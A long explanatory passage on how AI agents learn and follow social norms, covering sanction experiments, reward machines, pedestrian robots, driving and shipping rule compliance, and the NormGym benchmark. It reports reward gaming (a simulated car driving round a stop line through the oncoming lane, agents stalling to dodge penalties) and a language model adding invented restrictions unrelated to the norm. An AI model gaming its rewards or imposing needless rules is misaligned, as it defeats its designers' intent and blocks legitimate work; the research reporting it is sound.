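A better classifier would make fewer mistakes of this kind. Language models now learn from far more text than one comic strip, so *NormGym* uses arbitrary norms to prevent agents from relying on familiar ones from their training. But a larger collection of stories doesn't settle whose norms the agent should learn. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that the comic reflects Western ideas of an exemplary child at the time it was written. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* adds that parenting norms in children's stories can be out of date within 10 or 20 years, so robots trained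 on such stories may help old norms persist.

### Why punishing others is a problem

People also learn norms from how others react when they break them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how artificial agents could learn norms this way without a central authority, by watching and imitating each other and by rewarding, punishing or gossiping about what they see.

Such a system needs agents that are willing to punish, and punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward. *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma* shows this difficulty with a simple game. Two agents who cooperate earn 1 point each. An agent who exploits a cooperator earns more, say 1.5, and leaves the cooperator with 0. A punisher also cooperates, but fines anyone who exploits it. If the fine is 1 point and the punisher loses 0.3 points by imposing it, the exploiter ends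 up with 0.5 and the punisher with −0.3.

Exploiting a punisher therefore brings less reward than cooperating, which benefits everyone. But an agent that cooperates and never punishes gets 0 from an exploiter, where a punisher gets −0.3, and it does as well as a punisher in every other encounter. It benefits from the good behaviour that punishers bring about without helping to enforce it, which is the free-rider problem in enforcement. If all agents learn to leave the punishing to others, nobody punishes and the norm collapses.

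### How a pointless taboo can be useful

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided the free-rider problem by rewarding agents for punishing (*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, 2020). The final version of the paper appeared in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

In their game, eight deep agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of its later berries drops to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one caused the drop. The deadline in Pac-Man was so hard for the same reason.

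Human cultures have norms that protect against such delayed harms. Köster and colleagues give the example of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize, a custom in parts of Latin America. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a serious disease, though the people who follow the custom generally can't explain why.

The agents can fire a beam at each other, which takes 20 points from the agent that fires and 35 from the one it hits. The researchers compared three versions of the game. The first had no taboos. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others. Hitting a marked agent earned 35 points, a net gain of 15 after the 20 lost by firing. The third version added a "silly rule", an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

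Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo on the poison they did, because the punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. Surprisingly, they learned to avoid it even better when the harmless berry was also taboo.

The reason appears to be that an extra taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives the agents more chances to learn how to punish. The agents first stopped firing at random, then got better at hitting violators, and only then learned to avoid the taboo berries. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill for every taboo, but the agents have to learn to avoid each colour of taboo berry separately. Once they punish reliably, breaking any taboo quickly leads to a penalty.

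Two further results support this explanation. Among the 15 groups of agents with only the taboo on poison, those that punished more in early training later spent much less time poisoned, with a correlation of −0.79. In the groups with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which is too weak to rule out chance with 15 groups. The researchers also took single agents out of the game and placed each in a room containing only one object. Agents from the groups with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

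The silly rule also had a drawback, because each successful punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so a punishment has to prevent the group from eating at least seven berries while poisoned to make up for that loss. The groups with the silly rule earned more in total only in the middle of training, and the advantage had disappeared by the end. The advantage tended to be larger with more players, more colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but it didn't grow steadily with any of these.

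A designer therefore probably shouldn't add pointless norms to a working system. If pointless norms help by giving agents practice in enforcement, it would be simpler to provide that practice directly, before the agents encounter the real norms.

The experiment shows that agents can learn from each other's sanctions, but the norms came from the program, which specified which berries were taboo and marked the violators. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law and private citizens enforced it. They also concede that they gave the agents a "hefty reward" for punishing, and it is unclear where such a reward would come from outside a game. They suggest punishing agents that fail to punish as one possibility, but they didn't test it.

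### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the fixed list of taboos. In their games, an act counts as a violation only if the group tends to punish it.

Sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries, and can replant a bush in another colour. Berries grow faster the more common their colour is, so every agent does best if the whole field is one colour. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. They have to agree on a colour and prevent agents from leaving the planting to others.

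Each agent has a classifier, a second network that learns from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another. From a picture of the scene, it predicts whether the group would punish. The agent then receives a small internal reward:

- +0.2 for zapping another agent when the classifier predicts that the group would punish
- −0.4 for zapping when it predicts that the group would not
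- 0 for not zapping

An agent that leaves punishment to others therefore misses 0.2 points each time. These agents receive rewards for agreeing with the group, whereas Köster and colleagues rewarded theirs for enforcing rules fixed by the program.

This makes small differences in punishment grow. If agents happen to zap those who plant blue slightly more often than the rest, the classifiers learn the pattern, the internal reward strengthens it, and planting blue becomes a violation. On average over 20 runs, the most common colour covered more than half of the field, and the groups earned more than ordinary agents even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They zapped at least as much as ordinary agents, but more consistently, so the others learned from being punished. The method also worked in a second game, in which the agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean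 up.

In some runs, the field turned mostly blue, although no agent preferred blue. Blue had gained an early lead by chance, and from then on the agents punished any agent that tried to change it. The method gets a group to agree on a norm, whether or not the norm is good. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that some games might lead only to harmful or deeply unfair norms.

The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training. When the researchers let it continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One likely reason is that once enforcement succeeds and nobody violates the norm, the classifier gets no more examples of violations and may forget that the group disapproves of them.

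Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with access to the public record of every sanction. Because the classifier looks at a single picture, it can only learn norms whose violation is visible in that picture, which would rule out a norm about meeting deadlines. The researchers made violations visible by having agents change colour according to what they had last planted.

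The internal reward solves the free-rider problem only among agents whose designers all include it. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine self-driving cars from competing companies that learn local customs from one another's honking. A company could leave the reward out of its cars and rely on other companies' cars to enforce the customs, which would recreate the free-rider problem between companies.

### More recent work on sanctions

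Researchers have since looked for gentler and faster ways to pass on a norm. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) cites work by Tzeng and colleagues in which telling or hinting enforced norms faster than punishment alone. It also cites a method by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan that lets a newcomer infer a group's rules by Bayesian reasoning. The newcomer considers a set of possible rules and raises or lowers the probability of each as it watches the others. The inferred rules are explicit, so a person could read them.

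*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses correlated equilibria to explain how norms emerge. In a correlated equilibrium, everyone bases their behaviour on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. This helps explain why a group can settle on a norm as arbitrary as planting blue berries. Once everyone uses a colour as the signal for whom to punish, no single agent benefits from planting a different colour.

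In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report each other for violations, and a reported agent can be removed and earn nothing more. The agents compete for a limited total reward, so each benefits directly from getting a rival removed, which solves the free-rider problem. This also tempts agents to report innocent rivals, at least under the simplest version, which removes every reported agent. The paper also explores more robust versions. However, these agents don't have to discover the norms, because the norms are written in plain language in their instructions.

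### Learned or written?

The main advantage of learning norms is that the designer doesn't have to think of each one first, as they would when writing formulas. The MORAL agent avoided vases although no one had mentioned them, and a text classifier can classify any action that somebody can describe.

But the experiments depended on more human input than the idea suggests. Somebody chose to count ghosts, made the agents change colour, or decided which berries to mark. Without such help, the agents would have had to work out which of a situation's many features the norm was about, and that is much of the difficulty of learning an unwritten norm.

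None of these experiments tested the kinds of norms that are hardest to learn from punishments, and demonstrations of compliance may be a poor way to teach some of them. A demonstrator who always complies never shows what to do after breaking a norm, so an agent can't learn from these demonstrations that a late borrower should still return the book. It can also be unclear whether a demonstrator is following a norm or just doing what is efficient, a doubt that Scheutz and Little raised about their shoppers. Sanctions can resolve this, but only if somebody breaks the norm.

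Learned norms are harder to inspect than written ones, some more so than others. Noothigattu and colleagues inferred four weights, which are simple enough that anyone can see from them that the agent has learned to avoid eating ghosts. The rewards and classifiers in the deep agents are neural networks, and researchers found their mistakes only by testing them on particular cases.

Designers can combine the two approaches by treating learned norms as drafts. An agent could infer candidate rules from demonstrations or sanctions, as in the methods of Scheutz and Little and of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, and people could then correct the rules before a restraining bolt or a supervisor enforces them. A reviewer would have a good chance of spotting a rule that permits shooting robbers. A missing norm would be harder to spot, because the reviewer would have to think of it first, as would a designer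 writing the norms from scratch.

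## Does compliance survive in larger and more realistic tasks?

Pac-Man chooses among five moves, but a car's steering and speed can take any value within a range. DQN compares the values of a finite list of actions, so a designer would have to divide the controls into steps, while PPO can output continuous values directly. A traffic code also has far more rules than the three in the largest Pac-Man norm base, and the search for punishments, which already took thousands of core-hours in the game, gets harder with each added rule. Some rules are vague, such as the UK Highway Code's advice that drivers adapt their speed to the conditions. Other road users react to what the car does, unlike Pac-Man's ghosts, and sensors have to detect the facts that the game program supplied directly.

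Experiments with robots, cars and ships have each taken on some of these difficulties, usually by simplifying the rest.

### How wrong labels distort punishments

A restraining bolt relies on a labelling function to identify what is happening. On a road, a recognition program turns camera images into labels such as "red light". The automaton changes state according to these labels and triggers the punishment. If the program misses a red light, a car that drives through it goes unpunished, and if it mistakes a green light for a red one, the car is punished for driving lawfully.

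Suppose that passing a light without stopping saves time worth 10 points, and stopping is worth 0. The program misses 20 per cent of red lights and mistakes 5 per cent of green ones for red. The errors are random, and the car's own network can tell the colours apart. On average, the car then receives 80 per cent of the intended punishment for running a red light and 5 per cent of it for driving through a green one. The table gives the average value of driving on.

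| Punishment | Red light, perfect labels | Red light, faulty labels | Green light, faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 50 | −40 | −30 | 7.5 |
| 250 | −240 | −190 | −2.5 |

With the faulty labels, the punishment has to lie between 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 and 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 points. At 12 points, which would be enough with perfect labels, the car gains by running red lights. At 250 points, it stops at green lights too. If running a red light were worth 200 points and passing a green one still 10, no punishment would work, because it would have to exceed 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250 points, and the car would then stop at every light.

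Real errors are often systematic. If low sun makes the program miss every red light, the average punishment for running one in low sun is zero, however large a penalty the designer sets. A car that can recognise low sun could then learn to run red lights whenever the sun is low.

Labelling errors do more damage when a norm has a deadline. Under a plain ban, a wrong label affects a single step. But if a wrong label makes the automaton register that the merchant has reached the market, the automaton cancels the duty to get there before sunset. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63 per cent.

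Reward machines, like restraining bolts, use an automaton to determine the reward. Li, Chen and Vaezipoor (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, studied them with uncertain labels and tried predicting the automaton's state directly instead of recognising each fact separately. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) presents a general framework for deep agents that can't be sure, for example, whether a pedestrian is crossing or what another driver intends.

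*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a belief about which state the automaton is in, based on how likely each event is given the sensor readings. Suppose pedestrians are waiting at 5 per cent of crossings, and a sensor detects 90 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm at 10 per cent of empty crossings. After an alarm, the probability that somebody is there is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 32 per cent, so an agent that trusted every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. The paper's agents had to learn the automaton from noisy records, and still did about as well as agents with a handwritten one.

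These tasks reward the agent for actually reaching goals, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office. A restraining bolt instead calculates punishments from labels, which can be wrong, so even a careful agent can be punished unfairly. Training in a simulator makes the punishments fairer because the true facts are available there. Sensor errors then matter only once the agent leaves the simulator.

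### Robots among pedestrians

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) trained simulated agents to reach their goals quickly without colliding. The agents developed conventions even without being given a norm, but not always human ones. Under one policy, agents tended to pass oncoming agents on the right and also to overtake on the right, whereas people in North America generally overtake on the left.

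The researchers argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people make way for each other, but easy to specify what they should not do. They therefore penalised the agent for positions that break the convention, such as when an oncoming agent is one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to the right. This is the same idea as a violation specification, applied to distances and angles. The penalty zones don't have to be precise, but their size affects training. Shrinking them by 30 per cent increased the training needed from 700 episodes to 1250, and enlarging them could make learning unstable.

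An agent that habitually passes on one side rarely discovers the other by chance, because getting there would take a long series of random actions. Mirroring some of the practice paths solved this problem. Without mirrored paths, some policies still used the wrong side after 2000 episodes.

The next table shows how strongly the agents preferred the North American convention in 200 random test cases. The extra time is relative to walking straight to the goal.

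| Agents | Norm | Passing (%) | Crossing (%) | Overtaking (%) | Extra time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 90 | 68 | 37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | yes | 98 | 85 | 83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | no | 67 | 67 | 38 | 0.44 |
| 4 | yes | 88 | 71 | 70 | 0.46 |

The norm had the largest effect on overtaking, where it opposed the agents' own habit. The effect was weaker with four agents, perhaps because the punishment depended only on the nearest agent. Chen and colleagues estimate that following a norm increases the extra time by about 20 per cent, or a few hundredths of a second.

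They then installed the policy on a robot that travelled at walking pace through a university building. It drove to ten random goals, on average more than 50 metres apart. About ten people per minute came within two metres of it, students and tourists from outside the research team. A safety driver walked behind the robot and never had to intervene. The researchers report that the robot generally respected the norms, but they did not count violations.

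The robot's network received only the positions, speeds and sizes of the people nearby. This is enough information to keep to one side, but not to avoid walking between people in conversation. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists that norm alongside keeping a suitable distance and reacting to gestures. *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025) points out that a number of social norms depend on what people are doing rather than how they move, and describes its own method as an initial step towards including such information.

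### Who goes first?

Passing on the right works because everyone uses the same side, but when a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing together, one must go and the other must wait. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this situation into a computer game and recorded 3456 rounds between 96 people. Each player began with 50 points, lost some for changing speed, and earned 50 for crossing first. A collision left the driver with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

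By comparing good rounds with bad ones, the researchers identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** It becomes clear early on who will go first. The researchers measured this with a network that estimates the probability of each outcome.
- **Value alignment.** One player pushes ahead and the other gives way. An angle for each player runs from 0° (concerned only with its own progress) to 90° (concerned only with the other's), so the two should add up to about 90°.
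- **Advantage awareness.** The player who is closer, faster or has less to lose in a collision tends to go first.

Two agents were then trained with PPO. One received rewards only for the task. The other also received a reward for raising both players' expected scores, and punishments for lasting uncertainty and for angles that did not add up to 90°. By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. The first agent's angles added up to 75°, which means its encounters were too competitive.

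In a tournament of ten policies, the agent with the social rewards had the highest individual score and the highest combined score with its partners. The task-only agent scored fairly well, but largely in ways that lowered its partners' scores.

The social rewards may not explain all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues also doubled the second agent's weight on the probability of a collision, from 0.015 to 0.030, so it would probably have collided less even without the social rewards. None of the added rewards measures advantage directly, although the one for the combined score may encourage the agent to respect it. The partners in the tournament were also programs. In a separate test with people, an agent based on a language model, with the three principles in its instructions, achieved a combined score 43 per cent higher than that of two human players.

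In the same study, agents that imitated only the best human rounds did worse than agents that imitated all of them. The researchers think this is because the best rounds didn't include examples of people recovering when coordination fails.

### Cars and traffic rules

Even the duty to stop at a red light is hard to encode as a penalty. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated car that was first penalized for failing to brake within a fixed distance of the light. The car stopped too early when the distance was long, and when it was short, the car learned to avoid the penalty altogether and drive unsafely. The fixed distances were replaced with a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle ahead that the car has to stop behind.

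Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars with PPO on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 simulated vehicles in each scene. All the cars used the same network but had different penalty weights for collisions, red lights and comfort. The network received these weights as inputs, so it learned to drive under a range of punishments, and the designer could later choose among them without retraining.

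The researchers then tested the policy in another simulator, CARLA, and watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84 per cent happened because the two simulators defined the violation differently. In training, a car broke the rule if it touched the stop line while the light was red. In CARLA, it also broke the rule if it had crossed the line earlier but was not fully inside the junction when the light turned red. In the other 16 per cent, the car exploited the fact that the stop line covered only its own lane, and drove around it through the oncoming lane. Better cameras would not have caught this, because the label "crossed the line" was correctly false.

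The cars were not punished for ignoring stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from give-way signs. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, there was nobody to give way to. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14 per cent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Learning to avoid collisions had thus taught the cars to avoid most of the danger that stop signs are meant to prevent, but not to obey the signs themselves.

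A driving agent can score well and still break traffic rules. In *DriveZero* (2026), adding a red-light objective to the reward reduced violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six driving scores fell. Those scores don't count traffic-light violations, so a developer who relied on them would have rejected the improvement.

More complicated rules have appeared in two studies. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, wrote three German motorway rules in temporal logic:

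- Keep a safe distance, but if another car cuts in, restore the distance within a set time.
- Stay in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign.
- Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, except slightly faster when that traffic is congested.

Their car uses a conventional planner that looks two seconds ahead, which can be too short. A car passing a long lorry, for example, may notice a no-overtaking sign too late to move back. The researchers therefore trained a network to estimate future compliance, and the planner preferred paths with higher estimates. The network's estimate began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner without the network. The estimate was least reliable for the third rule, which depends most on other cars. The evaluation used such estimates and training rewards but did not count violations. The researchers ranked the rules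 in the order above but trained the network on each one separately, so they did not test how it handles a conflict between rules.

Huang and colleagues rewarded compliance and ran into the same problem that had caused the merchant to stall. The estimated value of a position dropped as the car neared its destination because fewer steps remained to earn rewards, so they had to add a reward for progress.

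*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, November 2026) combined traffic rules with labels from a camera image. The driving model first learned to imitate an expert. In a second stage, it generated several actions for each scene. Each action received +1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it broke, averaged over the rules, with a deduction for departing from the expert's action. This reward does not encourage stalling, because it scores one action at a time.

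The rules come from the UK Highway Code, and the researchers had to make them precise. They turned the advice to adapt one's speed into a speed limit for each of four factors (road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility) and used the lowest. They calculated the following distance by multiplying a basic distance by the largest of several multipliers. If fog and a wet road each doubled the distance, the two together would still only double it. The third rule requires the car to give way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain places.

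A separate vision-language model labelled each picture with terms such as "wet road". After training, the best version passed 97.6 per cent of the rule checks, up from 92.9 per cent, so failures fell by about two thirds. Its actions also moved closer to the expert's, and it never failed the check for giving way in the test scenes.

These results come from recorded scenes in a simulator, and the car did not drive through them. To pass the check for giving way, an action only had to begin slowing the car. Dagda and colleagues also used the same rule checker in training and testing. If the vision model overlooked a pedestrian, the checker would not apply the rule, and the pass rate would not reveal the mistake.

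### Ships under the collision rules

A method that checks every action can offer stronger guarantees. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, applied such a method to the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. When two ships are on a collision course, the rules may require one to give way and the other to hold its course and speed. If they meet head-on, both must turn right. A ship that gives way must turn far enough for the other to notice, which the researchers defined as at least 20 degrees.

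These duties have the structure that makes norms hard to learn. In their temporal-logic version, giving way is an achievement obligation, since the ship has 130 seconds to turn. Holding course is a maintenance obligation, which lasts until the ship no longer has priority. An emergency rule overrides both if the other ship fails in its duty and a collision threatens.

An automaton tracks which rule applies. In each situation, the program searches for manoeuvres that comply and withholds all other actions from the agent, which learns with PPO. The agent chooses among seven accelerations and seven turning rates because the program could not check infinitely many actions one by one.

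The researchers compared this agent with two others, one trained only on the task and one also punished for risky encounters. They tested all three in 600 invented encounters and in 49 reconstructed from a month of shipping records off the US coast. The table gives averages over ten agents of each kind.

| Training | Filter in tests | Goals reached, invented (%) | Collisions, invented (%) | Violations per run, invented | Goals reached, recorded (%) |
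|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 86.8 | 3.13 | 2.65 | 83.1 |
| With punishment | no | 90.7 | 2.85 | 2.24 | 84.7 |
| Task only | yes | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.3 |
| With punishment | yes | 47.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| With punishment and filter | yes | 86.3 | 0 | 0 | 78.2 |

The punishment reduced violations only slightly. It depended on the other ship's distance, direction and speed, not on the formal rules, so a restraining bolt with a punishment for each rule might have done better. In the invented encounters, adding the filter after training halved the share of goals reached, while agents trained with the filter reached goals almost as often as agents without it. Neufeld found the same pattern in the small Pac-Man maze. In the recorded encounters, which were easier, adding the filter during training or afterward made little difference.

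The proof of compliance assumes that there are only two ships, that no rule applies at the start, and that the agent observes the other ship without error. With three ships, the rules can conflict. A ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another, and the regulations do not specify which duty comes first. They also require a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk of collision but do not define how. Krasowski and Althoff wrote three emergency manoeuvres but could not prove that these minimise the risk, so they showed the absence of collisions only by experiment.

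The other ship in these tests followed a fixed path and never reacted to the agent. Of these studies, only the walking robot and crossing game studies tested a trained agent with people who could respond to it.

### Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

| System | Exceptions | Conflicts between norms | Duties after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot (Chen and colleagues) | The rules for passing and crossing lapse within three metres of the goal | Not addressed | None |
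| Self-play cars (Sisask and colleagues) | None | Adjustable weights | None |
| Motorway planner (Huang and colleagues) | Congestion, cars that cut in | Ranked but not tested | Restore the distance after another car cuts in |
| Highway Code model (Dagda and colleagues) | Conditions change the limits | All rules count equally | None |
| Ships (Krasowski and Althoff) | Holding course lapses when the ship must give way | Ranked, and the filter enforces the ranking | Emergency manoeuvre if the other ship fails to act |

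The two duties in the last column arise from somebody else's conduct. None of these systems has a duty that arises from the agent's own breach. The ship hardly needs one as long as its filter works, but the cars break rules. A car that has stopped beyond the line at a red light still has to decide whether to wait, reverse or clear the junction, and none of the rules in these experiments covers this.

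Weighting the three rules equally is a doubtful choice for the Highway Code model. An action that fails to give way to a pedestrian but follows the other two rules gets the same compliance score as one that gives way but is slightly too fast. Only the deduction for departing from the expert's action could make their overall scores differ.

How much task performance an agent loses depends on the kind of norm. Conventions about which side to use or who goes first help everyone get past each other, so the robot lost very little time and the agent in the crossing game gained points. A red light holds back one driver for the benefit of others, and *DriveZero*'s scores fell. The size of the loss also depends on what the score includes. If the score counts only goals reached in the invented encounters, the ship that learned from punishments alone did better than the one that never collided.

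## Does compliance hold when the place, the company or the norms change?

A hospital that buys a delivery robot may later move it to another building, use it alongside robots from another manufacturer, or change the rules about which corridors it may use. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it meets later. In a new building, the norm stays the same, but the agent has to recognise when it applies. The other manufacturer's robots may break the norm in front of the agent. If the hospital changes the norm, part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

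Few of the experiments described so far tested whether compliance holds under such changes. The Pac-Man and merchant agents each played on the map they had trained on. The self-play cars were tested in a second simulator, where most of their red-light violations occurred because that simulator defined the offence differently.

### A newcomer in a café

*NormGym*, published in November 2026, tests whether agents can pick up an unfamiliar norm in one place and follow it in another. The agent is a newcomer in a small public place, such as a café or a bank, drawn on a grid and shared with five to nine others. Its errand has two parts, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Everyone is subject to a norm that nobody explains to the newcomer. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross that everyone can see marks the agent for one step.

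The 50 norms are arbitrary "silly rules", so an agent can't guess them from general knowledge. They fall into four families. Access norms restrict where an agent may go, and procedure norms restrict how or when it may move. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who gets which seat, door or space.

The main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to complete both parts of the errand without violating the norm. The researchers designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. They tested each norm three times in the café where the agent had learned it and three times in a layout it had never seen. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of joint success in the café, then in the new layout.

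| Family (number of norms) | Example | DQN | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Leave only by the left door | 44.4 / 8.3 | 69.4 / 69.4 | 69.4 / 44.4 | 100 / 100 |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 0 / 0 | 48.5 / 54.5 | 45.5 / 57.6 | 84.8 / 84.8 |
| Coordination (16) | Queue in a zigzag | 0 / 0 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 20.8 / 29.2 | 91.7 / 83.4 |
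| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own seating area | 9.1 / 0 | 30.3 / 24.2 | 48.5 / 36.4 | 84.8 / 87.8 |
| All (50) | | 12.7 / 2.0 | 55.3 / 51.3 | 44.0 / 40.7 | 90.7 / 88.7 |

### What the DQN agents learned

The researchers trained a separate DQN agent for each norm, for a million steps in the café. Each agent's network received a symbolic map, the other agents' positions and shirt colours, and any red crosses, but not the norm itself. The table shows results for the version with convolutional layers. A simpler network with the same inputs reached 8.0 per cent in the café and 2.0 per cent in new layouts.

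Even the 12.7 per cent overstates how much the agents learned about the norms. Convolutional agents trained without any penalties reached 8.7 per cent, presumably because they didn't always take the shortest route and sometimes avoided violations by luck. In the new layouts, the agents trained without penalties succeeded in six of 150 tests, compared with three for those trained with penalties. The researchers trained each agent only once, so chance could account for differences of this size.

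The drop from 12.7 to 2.0 per cent doesn't show that the agents forgot the norms either. The agents without penalties completed nearly the whole errand in the café, but their task score, which gives half credit for half the errand, fell from 98.3 to 34.3 per cent in the new layouts. Most of them could no longer find their way, so we can tell little about whether they would have chosen the right door if they had reached it. The agents trained in a single layout, so a network could do well by memorising squares without learning what a door is.

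In the café, the agents with penalties mostly failed by standing still. They waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in a fifth of the tests they did nothing else. The rewards partly explain this. An agent earns 10 points for each half of the errand and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for a violation. Waiting through a whole 100-step test loses 10 points. An agent that finishes in 30 steps scores 17 if it complies, −3 if it commits one violation and −23 if it commits two. Collisions and discounting aside, an agent that would average at least two violations per test therefore scores higher by waiting.

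This fits the differences between the families of norms. An agent that ignores a norm about doors usually breaks it once, on its way out, while one that ignores "move only on even-numbered turns" breaks it on every other step. The convolutional agents completed 55.6 per cent of the errand under access norms and none of it under procedure and coordination norms.

To get the agents moving, the researchers added 6 points for each step towards the goal and subtracted 6 for each step away. This raised the convolutional agents' task score in the café from 16.0 to 54.7 per cent, but joint success fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per cent. Four steps towards the goal now earned more points than a violation lost, so an agent that had not learned a compliant route gained points by taking a forbidden one. Potential-based shaping is designed to avoid changing which policy is best, but the *NormGym* reward does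 not guarantee this. Neufeld and colleagues plan to adapt potential-based shaping for norms with deadlines.

These results provide little evidence about restraining bolts. A bolt would give the agent the state of an automaton that tracks the norm, and the *NormGym* agents had no such input. For example, one procedure norm allows agents to sit down only after visiting a certain zone, but the network's inputs don't include whether the agent has already been there.

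### Agents that can put the norm into words

The language models in the table had only 200 steps in the café to infer each norm. At every step, the model received a picture and a description of the scene, chose a move, and wrote down its current belief about the norm. It also had access to its last ten steps and a few earlier violations. The researchers then froze the last belief and gave it to the model for the tests.

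A DQN agent starts with random weights and has to learn both the errand and the norm from points alone. A language model has already learned from text what queues and exits are. Its weights don't change in the café, so it carries only a sentence to the next place, and "leave by the left door" means the same in a bank as in a café. This is probably why Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, lost only four percentage points in new layouts.

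Working out the norm was harder than following it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when the researchers told it the norm. The best human performance on each norm averaged 88 per cent, which shows that people can solve the tests but doesn't measure how well they usually do. The four smaller open models scored between 0 and 4 per cent. The tests did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

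The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm and were punished, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave without being punished. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. It saw other agents make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but revised the belief only after it was punished itself.

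The final beliefs also included many invented rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's beliefs, 43 per cent were restrictions unrelated to the norm. In one queueing test, it described the queue correctly but added a prescribed route to the exit and several areas to avoid. Such rules don't necessarily cause violations, and the model still had the highest joint success. But they restrict the agent for no reason, as a rule against ever turning right on red would, and they lower joint success only if they stop the agent from finishing.

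### Practice on other norms

Designers would like an agent to learn how to learn norms, so that it can deal with ones that don't exist yet. *NormGym* tried this with a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuning it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. It trained a separate copy for each family of norms, so each copy only had to cope with new variants of a familiar kind of norm.

Before training, the model had no joint successes. Training it to choose compliant moves raised the joint success rate to 2.0 per cent, while training it to judge whether someone else's move broke the norm left the rate at zero. Training it on both together raised the rate to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 tests (three for each of the 17 norms).

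The training did teach the skills themselves. Given a record of past events under a norm it hadn't trained on, the model that practised both skills judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6 per cent of the time. The untrained model scored 53.4 per cent, and guessing would give 50. But the trained model still couldn't make much use of this over a whole errand, and its beliefs about the norm changed as little as before when it watched others in the café. The base model is much smaller than the leading ones, so the same training might achieve more with a stronger model.

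### From a shop to a factory

A designer can also make transfer easier by keeping the details of a place out of what the agent learns. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) wrote norms for abstract roles. These norms require a buyer to take the goods and then pay at the place for paying. A separate mapping, which functions as a set of constitutive norms, specifies what counts as each role in a particular place. In a simulated shop, the robot Robby counted as the buyer, a battery as the goods and the cash register as the place for paying.

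Robby learned with PPO and received a reward for complying with all the norms. In one version, its sensors identified every object, which took 162 input numbers. In the abstract version, they identified only the objects that mattered for the norms and otherwise detected only that something was there, which took 39. With 13 different items on sale, nearly all of the ten training runs succeeded with the abstract inputs, but only one of ten did with the full inputs.

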